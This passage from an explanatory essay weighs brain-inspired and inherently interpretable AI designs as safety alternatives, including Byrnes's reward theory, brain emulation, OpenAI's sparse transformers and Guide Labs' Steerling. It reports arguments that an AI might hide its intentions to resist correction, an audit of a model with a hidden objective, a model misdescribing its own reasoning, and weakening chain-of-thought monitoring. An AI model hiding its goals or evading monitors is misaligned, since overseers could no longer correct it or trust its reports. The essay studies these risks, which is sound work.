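Brain data might be more useful where people can't easily explain their own judgements, as in moral decisions. But an early attempt to fine-tune language models on brain scans of people making such decisions showed no benefit, possibly because there was so little data. Simply asking people is an alternative to recording their brains, and may yield more information. By the roadmap's estimates, speech conveys about 39 bits a second, while many other kinds of behaviour convey at most 10. Researchers have extracted about 13 bits a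 second from electrodes and about 7 from fMRI scanners, which cost far more than a questionnaire.

In their proposal for cognitive architectures, Mineault and colleagues wanted to study tasks on which people greatly outperform AI, such as the ARC puzzles. Large models have since almost solved even the harder version, ARC-AGI-2, which weakens the argument that AI needs human-like built-in knowledge to reason well. A design with separate modules might still be easier to check.

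The roadmap describes many of the approaches as speculative and calls for a theory of when and why imitating the brain improves safety. It also notes that AI is progressing much faster than brain recording. Its larger projects would run for up to seven years, or until 2031 if they began in 2024.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has given the most detailed account of where a brain-like AI would get its values. He published it as an online series in 2022 and described a thorough revision in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do anything human minds can do.

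Byrnes divides the brain by how each part gets its abilities. The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. He thinks it starts with almost no knowledge, like an artificial network with random weights, and learns from experience. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify most of its circuits, which produce innate drives such as hunger, pain and the desire for company. The steering subsystem also sends the learning subsystem reward signals that determine what an animal learns to pursue. People and squirrels have broadly similar learning machinery, but a squirrel's steering subsystem rewards it for burying nuts.

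One difficulty for this theory is that genes can't anticipate what a person will learn. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who also contributed to the roadmap, gives an example in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He would feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admired, yet no innate circuit could contain the concept of a scientist. Byrnes's answer is that the brain has hundreds or thousands of *Thought Assessors*, circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Marblestone explains the idea with laughter:

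1. An innate circuit makes a baby laugh when it notices a hint of danger but is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles it.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict the laughter.
3. Connections from neurons that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken.
4. As the child learns more abstract concepts, the assessor can respond to a joke or an awkward silence.
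5. The steering subsystem uses such predictions when it calculates rewards, and the rewards shape what the child learns next.

In this way, an instinct that began with tickling becomes attached to concepts that the child didn't have at birth.

### Why a brain-like AI might not care about people

The programmers of a brain-like AI would have to supply its steering subsystem themselves. Byrnes describes this as a slot in the source code for a reward function, "in which they can put whatever they want." If they put the wrong code there, he argues, the AI would be "callously indifferent to human welfare," even if its learning algorithm closely resembled the brain's.

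Byrnes expects programmers to get this wrong by default. Some people with little empathy are excellent planners and scientists, so general intelligence doesn't seem to require kindness. A company would be more likely to reward its AI for something the company wants, such as a better solar cell or a larger bank balance. A clever enough machine also wouldn't work out on its own that it ought to be good. Byrnes writes that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games, "won't start fighting for justice" if its reward is always zero. It will make random moves forever.

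Developers of today's reinforcement learning systems often get the reward wrong too, but they can watch what the system does, switch it off and try again. Byrnes thinks this will stop working once an AI is good enough at planning. An AI with long-term goals would see that its developers might change those goals and would plan to prevent this, perhaps by hiding its intentions until nobody could stop it.

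A careful upbringing wouldn't solve the problem either, because a brain-like AI would keep learning after its release, much as children who move to a distant city pick up habits their parents never taught them. Byrnes argues that in the long run its behaviour would depend mostly on its reward function and on the real world.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes discusses two ways to avoid the danger. A "controlled" AI would have the goals its designers chose, and a "social-instinct" AI would have drives like those behind human friendship and compassion. Nobody knows how to write the code for either.

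Byrnes's neuroscience is controversial. As he acknowledges, evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker believe that the cortex has specialised abilities from birth. If they are right, copying the cortex might also copy some human social abilities. But an AI could understand people without wanting to treat them well, so these abilities would not necessarily make it safe.

A bigger uncertainty is whether anyone will build AI this way. Marblestone concedes that if large language models can reach general intelligence, Byrnes's model is of little use to AI safety researchers. Byrnes doubts that they can. He thinks today's language models mostly follow instructions because they learned by imitating people, and that this also limits what they can discover. But developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, which makes the contrast with brain-like AI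 less sharp than it was. So his warning about badly chosen rewards may apply to ordinary AI as well.

### Marblestone's sweet lesson

Marblestone takes a more hopeful view of the same theory. In the Asterisk essay, he divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, which are the losses and rewards that determine what a system learns. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected the training signals. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain's own signals. His "sweet lesson", in contrast to Sutton's bitter lesson, is that brains contain systems that supply training signals as well as systems that learn from them, and that AI researchers could learn from how the brain produces those signals.

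Some evidence supports this. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company. Young songbirds get bursts of dopamine when a note comes closer to their tutor's song, and this response weakens when they sing to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that even small brains use many different training signals.

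These findings support the general idea that innate circuits guide learning, including social learning. They don't show that Thought Assessors exist as Byrnes describes them, and a mouse that dislikes being alone isn't necessarily kind. Marblestone himself notes that nobody has validated the theory in detail, and that a full understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to an AI much more intelligent than people.

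Mineault and colleagues explain why the brain's rewards are hard to measure. Many dopamine neurons appear to signal a *reward prediction error*, the gap between what an animal expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the total future reward the animal expected in its previous situation, V(s′) is what it expects now, and γ discounts later rewards, as in DeepMind's Atari system. In principle, a researcher who measured δ could work backwards to the reward:

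r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Suppose the animal expected 2 units of reward before and expects 1 unit now. If γ is 0.9 and the dopamine signal is 0.5, the reward was 0.5 + 2 − 0.9 = 1.6. But to calculate this, the researcher would need to know the animal's expectations as well as the signal. Different dopamine neurons also carry different signals, and rewards change with the animal's state. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but not to one that has just drunk.

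Another way to look for the brain's goal is to train artificial networks on different goals and see which network best matches the brain. This has not worked well. In one study, models trained to predict the next word and models trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting brain activity in people listening to English podcasts. The listeners spoke only English, so they can't have been translating from German. Evidently, a good match doesn't reveal the brain's goal. Scores on a leading benchmark of how well vision models match the brain had also stayed flat for six years.

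Copying the general form of the brain's rewards would be easier. The roadmap discusses the thought experiment of an AI that turns the world into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Many human drives weaken as a person satisfies them, and an AI with such a drive would get less reward from each extra paperclip. The idea is sensible, but a programmer doesn't need to study the brain to write a reward that shrinks. Brain research would add more if it explained something programmers don't know how to write, such as concern for others.

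Marblestone thinks that testing the theory properly would take "some brain mapping megaprojects" and more than a few years. He works at Convergent Research, which sets up large research projects, so he is not a neutral judge of whether they are needed. Still, his proposal would test a hypothesis, unlike the Human Brain Project's simulations, because researchers could look for Thought Assessors and fail to find them. But he expects the search to be "something of a fishing expedition" without a more unified map of the brain.

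### Would it be easier to understand?

People have long experience of predicting each other, and they might be able to use it to predict a machine that thought as they do. Such a machine might hold familiar concepts and perhaps make familiar mistakes. This is a reasonable argument for a close copy of a human mind. It is much weaker for a machine that shares only the brain's learning algorithm, because people predict each other well partly through having the same drives, which that machine would not share.

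Brain-like AI might not be easier to interpret either. Mineault and colleagues point out that AI researchers can read every weight in an artificial network, record all its activity without noise and replace any part of it. Neuroscientists can do very little of this in a brain. The roadmap even suggests that neuroscience now has more to gain from AI interpretability than the other way round.

A brain-like AI would run on a computer, so researchers could inspect it as thoroughly as a language model. But Byrnes doubts that inspection would keep it safe. Some of its knowledge might be as hard to put into words as a charismatic salesperson's instincts. Even if researchers could interpret one piece of knowledge with careful work, there would be millions more. The AI would also keep learning, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to check again, and might lose to a competitor that didn't.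 He supports interpretability research as part of a safety plan but objects to relying on it alone. He also considers it irrelevant whether language models are harder to interpret than brain-like AI, because these problems would remain either way.

### Copying a whole person

Whole brain emulation would avoid the problem of writing a reward function, because the copy would include the original person's hypothalamus. It would have to reproduce the brain processes that produce the person's behaviour, not just imitate the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation that reproduced those processes would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

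In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why emulation might be safer than other routes to general AI. An emulated mind would be easier for people to understand, it would inherit human motives, and building it would require so much scanning and computing equipment that others could see it coming and prepare.

Mineault and colleagues see flaws in all three. A mind running much faster than a person's might be hard to predict. Human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power. Rough early emulations might also help researchers build better ones, so the final steps could come quickly. But they add that emulation doesn't have to be perfectly safe, only safer than the alternatives. An emulated person with a conscience could be dangerous at high speed but still safer than a machine without one.

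Bostrom also worried that researchers pursuing emulation could, before they achieved it, copy some of the brain's algorithms and build a powerful brain-like AI that they understood poorly and that lacked human motives. Even a successful emulation wouldn't end the danger, because someone might later build another kind of advanced AI, and humanity would then have to survive two risky transitions instead of one.

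Byrnes shares the worry about what would come first. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), he argues that building brain-like AI takes far less understanding than explaining the brain in full, and compares the understanding needed to knowing how to train a convolutional network. A designer can replace a missing piece of the brain with ordinary software, whereas emulation requires the original piece, and possibly one particular person's version of it.

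A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, extends this argument. Its author thinks a true emulation would be very valuable, but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm, because AI developers would use whatever already worked. Emulation researchers may also fill gaps in their data with machine learning. Training a replacement part that works is much easier than training one that works the way a human brain does, so each replacement could make the system more capable and less human.

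The post considers several ways round this:

- *Secrecy.* One large project could do all the work and publish nothing until it had finished. The author doubts that anyone could prevent leaks from such a big and lengthy project.
- *Copying without understanding.* Researchers could scan a brain and run the copy without working out its algorithms. But tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, and AI developers could use the piece.
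- *Leaving out learning.* An emulation could include fast electrical signals but not the slower changes behind memory. It might be accurate for half a minute, but it couldn't form new long-term memories or concepts, so the author thinks it would be about as useful as a modern language model.

The argument's weakest assumption is that partial results would be so useful to AI developers. The author concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have achieved so far. MICrONS fits that explanation, since mapping a cubic millimetre of cortex has not yet revealed a new learning algorithm. The danger therefore depends on neuroscience becoming far more productive. That is possible, and investors are betting on it. According to the post, a company called Flourish has $500 million and hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm".

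### How far emulation has come

Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The table summarises its account of the field in September 2025.

| Animal | What researchers had achieved |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | A complete wiring diagram, and models with virtual bodies that reproduce specific behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | Recordings from nearly the whole brain, and wiring diagrams that still needed checking |
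| Fruit fly | Several complete wiring diagrams of adult brains, and whole-brain models that reproduce the activity of known circuits |
| Mouse | Recordings from about a million neurons in the cortex at once |
| Human | Simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with greatly simplified neurons |

No method had yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Most models left out the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Scientists also disagreed about how much detail an emulation needs, and had no standard test of whether one had succeeded.

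The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm diagram to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But a human brain has 86 billion neurons, so mapping it all would cost $8.6 trillion even at $100 per neuron, and human neurons are larger and more complicated. Mineault and colleagues estimate a cost of $20 trillion to $59 trillion by extrapolating from existing electron microscope methods. Just correcting the map of a mouse brain would take people an estimated 300,000 to one million years of work.

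A newer method might avoid most of that work. Researchers would give each neuron its own molecular barcode, expand the tissue and read the barcodes with ordinary light microscopes, so that software could tell which fragments belong to the same cell. According to the roadmap, if this works at scale, a human wiring diagram might cost less than $1 billion and take less than ten years. The diagram would still lack much of the information needed to simulate a brain from it, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with learning.

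Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in brain mapping and to make sophisticated simulations of neural circuits possible. That would help neuroscience but weaken the case for emulation as a safety plan, because if emulation depends on very capable AI, it will probably arrive too late to be the safe alternative to that AI.

### Which neuroscience to speed up

Brain research could make AI more capable as well as safer, so some researchers ask which parts of that research to speed up. This is an example of *differential development*, or advancing technologies that lower risk ahead of those that raise it. Mineault and colleagues apply a version of this idea by favouring work that improves safety without greatly increasing what AI can do.

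In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) recommends that scientists understand the steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, long before they understand the cortex. If they understand the cortex first, companies could build powerful brain-like AI before anyone knows how to make it care about people. He thinks neuroscience is heading in the wrong direction, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning areas. The hypothalamus and brainstem are also harder to understand than the cortex, because they contain hundreds of specialised circuits instead of one repeated pattern.

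This is why he supports wiring diagrams. A diagram of the cortex mostly shows what one animal has learned, as the weights of a trained network do, and reveals the learning algorithm only indirectly. A diagram of the hypothalamus would show the innate circuits themselves. The MICrONS results are consistent with his claim about the cortex.

He also thinks wiring diagrams would improve the chances of emulation. If scientists already had a complete diagram of a human brain when they worked out the brain's algorithms, emulation might arrive only slightly later than other brain-like AI. He wrote that it was "not crazy" to hope for diagrams of whole human brains in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the adult fruit fly diagram replied that even mapping a whole mouse brain within about a decade was somewhat optimistic.

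It may be hard to speed up only the safe part of neuroscience. The same microscopes and software can map both the cortex and the hypothalamus, and their funders can't control how other laboratories use them. Knowledge of the steering subsystem could also make AI more capable. Marblestone notes that innate rewards encourage play and exploration, which help animals learn, and Byrnes himself expects general AI to need something like curiosity. A company could copy the circuits for curiosity without copying those for compassion.

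Even so, mapping the steering circuits is a much smaller job than emulating a person. The human hypothalamus is roughly four cubic centimetres, about 4,000 times the volume of the MICrONS block. If barcoding eventually reaches the roadmap's hoped-for price of less than $1 million per cubic centimetre, mapping a hypothalamus would cost under $4 million. Byrnes suspects that the drives behind human social life differ even from a chimpanzee's, so researchers would probably need human tissue. They would then have to work out what the circuits do, which a wiring diagram alone can't show.

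## Can AI be built to be interpretable without falling behind?

Developers who want AI that people can understand can start from an ordinary transformer instead of the brain, and restrict its architecture or training so that its internals are easier to read. The resulting model still has to compete with scaled deep learning, as the brain programmes did, and every restriction removes something gradient descent could have used to lower the loss.

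Two recent attempts involved different compromises. OpenAI built small models that people can interpret down to single connections, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones. A start-up called Guide Labs built a much larger model with far less computing overhead, but people can interpret only the last step of its calculation.

### Measuring the safety cost

The clearest way to state the safety cost of an interpretable model is as a multiple of computing power:

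safety cost = C_interpretable(L) / C_ordinary(L)

Here C(L) is the computation a design needs to reach loss L. A ratio of 3 means that the design needs three times as much computation as the baseline to reach the same loss. The same kind of ratio can be calculated for training data. The computation needed to run the finished model should be measured separately, because a popular model may use more computation answering questions than it used in training. All these figures require a matched baseline.

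Researchers often report the gap in loss at equal computation instead, but a constant gap can hide a growing difference in the computation needed to reach the same loss. In the Chinchilla formula, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is computation. With the original exponents, this is about C^(−0.154). Suppose an ordinary model has 0.25 of avoidable loss left and an interpretable one has 0.30. The ordinary design could have reached 0.30 with less than a third of the computation, because (0.30/0.25)^(1/0.154) is about 3.3. If both designs get 100 times more computation and the gap stays at 0.05, the ordinary model's avoidable loss falls to about 0.12, and the ordinary design could have matched the interpretable model with about a ninth of the computation.

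### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Ordinary transformers are hard to interpret partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while one concept spreads over many neurons. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to discourage superposition by leaving each neuron only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

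The researchers trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The networks started dense, and the share of nonzero weights shrank gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the *circuit*, the smallest part of the network that could still do the job:

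1. They gave every node a switch. A node is a place where the network reads, computes or writes a single number.
2. Switching a node off froze it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer carried information about the case at hand.
3. Gradient descent searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error low. An on-off switch has no useful slope, so the researchers used a surrogate gradient, as designers of spiking networks do.
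4. They stopped at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
5. They counted the connections that remained.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The researchers also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit, and the model became much worse at the task.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, finds the mark that the first neuron detected. It copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model writes.

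The researchers could better test their understanding on a second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The network detects opening brackets, then averages the detector's output over all the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the network should treat a long nested list like a short flat one. When the researchers tried long nested lists, the model did start closing them with too few brackets. Putting a comment with unmatched brackets before a flat list caused the opposite error. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists.

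This is a higher standard than most interpretability research meets, since the explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had seen. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is a fairly lenient test. Under a stricter test, which replaces a node's value with other values it takes in normal use, their circuits are not fully faithful.

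### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their interpretable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At the rate AI computing power has been growing, a developer who built such models would be three to eight years behind.

Some of this comes from poor engineering that later work could fix. For instance, many neurons in the sparse models die during training and then contribute nothing. The rest comes from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. The scattered zeros in a sparse model make the fast circuits nearly useless. The problem seems to go beyond another lost hardware lottery. The researchers think even a chip designed for sparse models would fall short, because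 it would need a lot of extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. They conclude that nobody will train a frontier model this way.

More encouragingly, when the researchers made a network wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. But they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and current language models have many billions. When Gao announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked how it would scale to something like the goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve much more than a handful of neurons.

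A more realistic use for sparse models is to study dense ones. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate between the two at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's "quote type" value from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest doing the same for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far less computation than explaining a whole model.

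A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in the dense models it examined. Explaining individual weights is still far from explaining a decision that depends on thousands of them.

### Steerling and its concepts

Guide Labs left the transformer almost untouched and added a *concept module* just before the output. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the result, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. An automated system first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient descent" or "Mediterranean cuisine". During training, the module learned to rebuild the transformer's internal state as a sum of three parts: k from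 these named concepts, u from concepts the model found for itself, and a remainder e. The score of each possible next token y is then

score(y) = k·w_y + u·w_y + e·w_y

where w_y is the list of output weights for that token. Because this is plain addition, anyone can see exactly how much each concept added to the score. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. Suppression needed some care. When the engineers simply subtracted a concept related to publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, so they now subtract only from the words the concept favours.

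Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, puts the concept module's share of the output at more than 84%. The share counts named and unnamed concepts together:

share = (|k·w_y| + |u·w_y|) / (|k·w_y| + |u·w_y| + |e·w_y|)

If the three parts were 1, 8 and 1, the share would be 90%, even though human-labeled concepts supplied only a tenth of the total. A high share is therefore weak evidence that people can understand the output.

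The bigger limitation is that the transformer below the concept module is as opaque as any other. The concept module holds about 4% of Steerling's weights. A user can learn that the concept "gradient descent" raised a word's score, but not why the transformer activated that concept, which is mostly what someone worried about a model's hidden goals needs to know. Guide Labs describes Steerling as "not a fully transparent model".

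### How much did Steerling give up?

The company compared Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
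| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling is about 11% below the average of the other six, which is respectable for a model trained on less computation. But its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. According to the full technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Steerling's training ended with 150 billion tokens from a mixture containing extra code and maths, which probably explains that score. LLaMA2 is also from 2023, and training data has improved a lot since then. The table includes no ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text, so we can't tell from it how much the concepts lower performance.

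A separate set of smaller experiments does have matched baselines. Guide Labs trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept module, at training budgets spanning a factor of about a thousand. The versions with concepts had slightly higher losses, and the gap did not widen as the models grew. This is the most encouraging result in this area, but once the loss curves start to flatten, a fixed gap in loss may still mean a growing gap in the computation needed to reach the same loss.

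Guide Labs also used its small models to predict Steerling's final loss, and came within 0.11. By the Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 0.057 lower than Gopher's. The comparison is rough because the kinds of model and the text differ, but an error of 0.11 is too large to confirm that a small gap stayed small at 8 billion weights.

The concept module takes up a smaller share of a larger model. It makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights and would make up under 1% of a frontier model, assuming that 33,000 concepts are still enough to cover the much broader knowledge in a frontier model.

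Outsiders have used Steerling more than they have tested it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes an experiment in which example answers in the prompt made the model overconfident about medical questions. The concepts whose influence changed most were about general procedures and reasoning, not medicine. This is a useful clue, but it doesn't show that those concepts caused the overconfidence.

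A sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any real effect on its decisions. This is partly wrong, because the model's output scores are sums of the concepts' contributions. But a concept labelled "state elections" could also come to carry other information that helps prediction, making its label misleading. Guide Labs checks for this by having a language model judge whether the words each concept favours fit its label. Outside researchers could also change one concept at a time and check whether only the expected behaviour changes.

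### Analysing ordinary models afterwards

The main alternative is to train the best model possible and study it later. This doesn't reduce performance, and it works on models that people already use. But the analysis takes work and may miss things.

The most common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

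h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that ideally corresponds to one concept, and nearly all the a's are zero at any moment. This resembles Steerling's concept module, except that the model wasn't trained to use the dictionary. In 2024 Gao and others at OpenAI built a dictionary with 16 million entries for GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed states instead of the real ones. By the measure used for interpretable models, losing what the dictionary missed was equivalent to training GPT-4 with about a tenth of the computation.

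In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used related methods to trace how one of their Claude models answered individual questions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before producing "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They got satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts. Gao and colleagues point out that such methods don't fully explain how attention heads select which parts of the text to draw on, and that the circuits may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose.

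These tools can already help with safety. In another Anthropic experiment that year, researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. Sparse autoencoders were one of several methods the successful teams used. But Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found that simpler detectors were better than sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests, and gave the autoencoders a lower priority.

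Ordinary models may be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's calculations can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with the entries of an autoencoder. If that holds for the largest models, some of the readability gained through sparse training is available without it. But a short list of neurons isn't automatically easy to understand, because each neuron may still respond to several things.

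As of late 2026, researchers can answer some specific questions about powerful models and test the answers by intervening on the models, but they can't list everything such a model has learned to pursue.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since before the rise of chatbots that this approach is a mistake where decisions have high stakes. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she points out that an explanation can't match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

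Rudin also denies that accuracy and interpretability usually conflict. Her best-known example is COMPAS, proprietary software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model with three short rules was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. She argues more generally that when many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple.

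Advocates of scale reply that language is a different sort of problem. A court record already has meaningful columns, such as age and previous offences. A language model gets raw text and has to learn its own features, and its loss keeps falling as developers add weights. Developers are nowhere near the point where simple and complicated models perform equally well. OpenAI's multiple of 100 to 1,000 is strong evidence that interpretability requires giving something up, at least when it comes from sparse weights. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

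Steerling's small performance gap is some evidence for Rudin's view, although its transformer is the kind of black box she objects to. Her criticism of explanations also applies less to research that intervenes inside a model. Replacing a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California tests a claim about what the model computes, whereas the explanations she criticised mostly approximated a model's outputs from outside.

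### What became of cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, proposed to make AI understandable by making it reason as people do. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* describes the goal of this approach, called "cognitive emulation," as a system "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." The system would combine limited components whose steps people could follow and check, so that its developers would know in advance what it couldn't do.

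One reason someone might want AI built to be interpretable is that current models can misdescribe how they reach an answer. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had done the addition, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

In Marr's terms, Conjecture wanted to copy human thought at the level of the algorithm and ignore the neurons, but nobody knows that algorithm. People do much of their thinking without knowing how, and the reasons they give are often guesses. Sutton's bitter lesson applies to this plan much more directly than to the brain programmes. A developer could use a language model for each component, but then every component would be opaque, even if the connections between them were clear.

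Conjecture later began calling the idea "cognitive software" and promoted tools for building AI from components and automating office work, while Leahy put much of his effort into persuading governments to regulate AI. The company apparently never published a comparison between a finished cognitive emulation and an ordinary model, so we don't know how much performance, if any, the plan would sacrifice for safety.

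### Are brain-like designs easier to read?

Some features borrowed from the brain make AI easier to interpret. Most neurons in the brain connect to only a tiny share of the others, and OpenAI's experiments show that sparse connections make circuits smaller. Kosowski and colleagues designed Dragon Hatchling so that few of its neurons are active at once, and they found individual connections that strengthened when a text mentioned a currency or a country.

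Sparse wiring alone does not make a network interpretable. The mouse cortex is also sparsely connected, and the MICrONS map has not revealed the cortex's algorithm. OpenAI's circuits were small because training had pushed the network to do simple tasks with few parts and the researchers could switch off any part.

Other brain-like features probably make a model harder to interpret. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model stores only lists of numbers between its repeated passes. In the simpler Tiny Recursive Model, researchers can turn the current answer into a grid after each pass, but the scratchpad stays unreadable. Continual learning adds the problem Byrnes raised, that developers would have to keep rechecking the model as its weights change. OpenAI's circuits come from models whose weights are fixed.

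Today's leading language models write out part of their reasoning in words, known as a *chain of thought*, before they act. Nobody designed this for safety, but it makes the models easier to check, because another model or a person can read the text and look for signs of trouble. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a unique but fragile opportunity. The text is an imperfect record of the model's reasoning, as Claude's account of its arithmetic suggests, and it may not remain available. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government institute that tests models before their release, warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Architecture is part of the reason. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that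 some architectural changes make a model better at reasoning without writing anything down. A brain-like design that did all its thinking in hidden loops would have no chain of thought, so its developers would need some other way to check it.

### How far the comparison with the brain programmes goes

Interpretable models share some of the brain programmes' problems. Competing models improve every few months, and customers mostly pay for ability. Interpretable models also depend on the unproven premise that whatever makes a model capable can be broken into pieces people can understand. Their designers can be tempted to judge success by a small circuit or a high concept share because these are easier to measure than human understanding, much as the Human Brain Project found users easier to count than discoveries about the brain.

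But most interpretable models build on the winning technology, deep learning. Steerling is a transformer with an extra part, trained by gradient descent on ordinary text. When someone develops a better way to filter data or a faster chip, Guide Labs can use it too. Markram's simulations, by contrast, got no closer to intelligence when deep learning improved. Weight-sparse models are an intermediate case, because they use the same data and training method as ordinary models but can't make good use of the chips.

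The feedback is also much faster. A team can train interpretable and ordinary models at several small sizes, plot both losses and estimate how far the interpretable ones lag before asking for a large budget. OpenAI's researchers learned from models with a few million active weights that their method would never produce a frontier system, and they changed their plans.

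## How should a proposed alternative to current AI be judged?

OpenAI's researchers learned from small models alone that weight-sparse networks would not reach the frontier. A funder considering a ten-year brain programme, however, has to decide long before seeing results, relying mostly on what the applicants for the money say. The earlier programmes suggest what to ask them, but it helps to first list the separate ways an alternative to current AI can fail.

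### A simple model of the decision

The value of backing an alternative for the sake of safety is roughly

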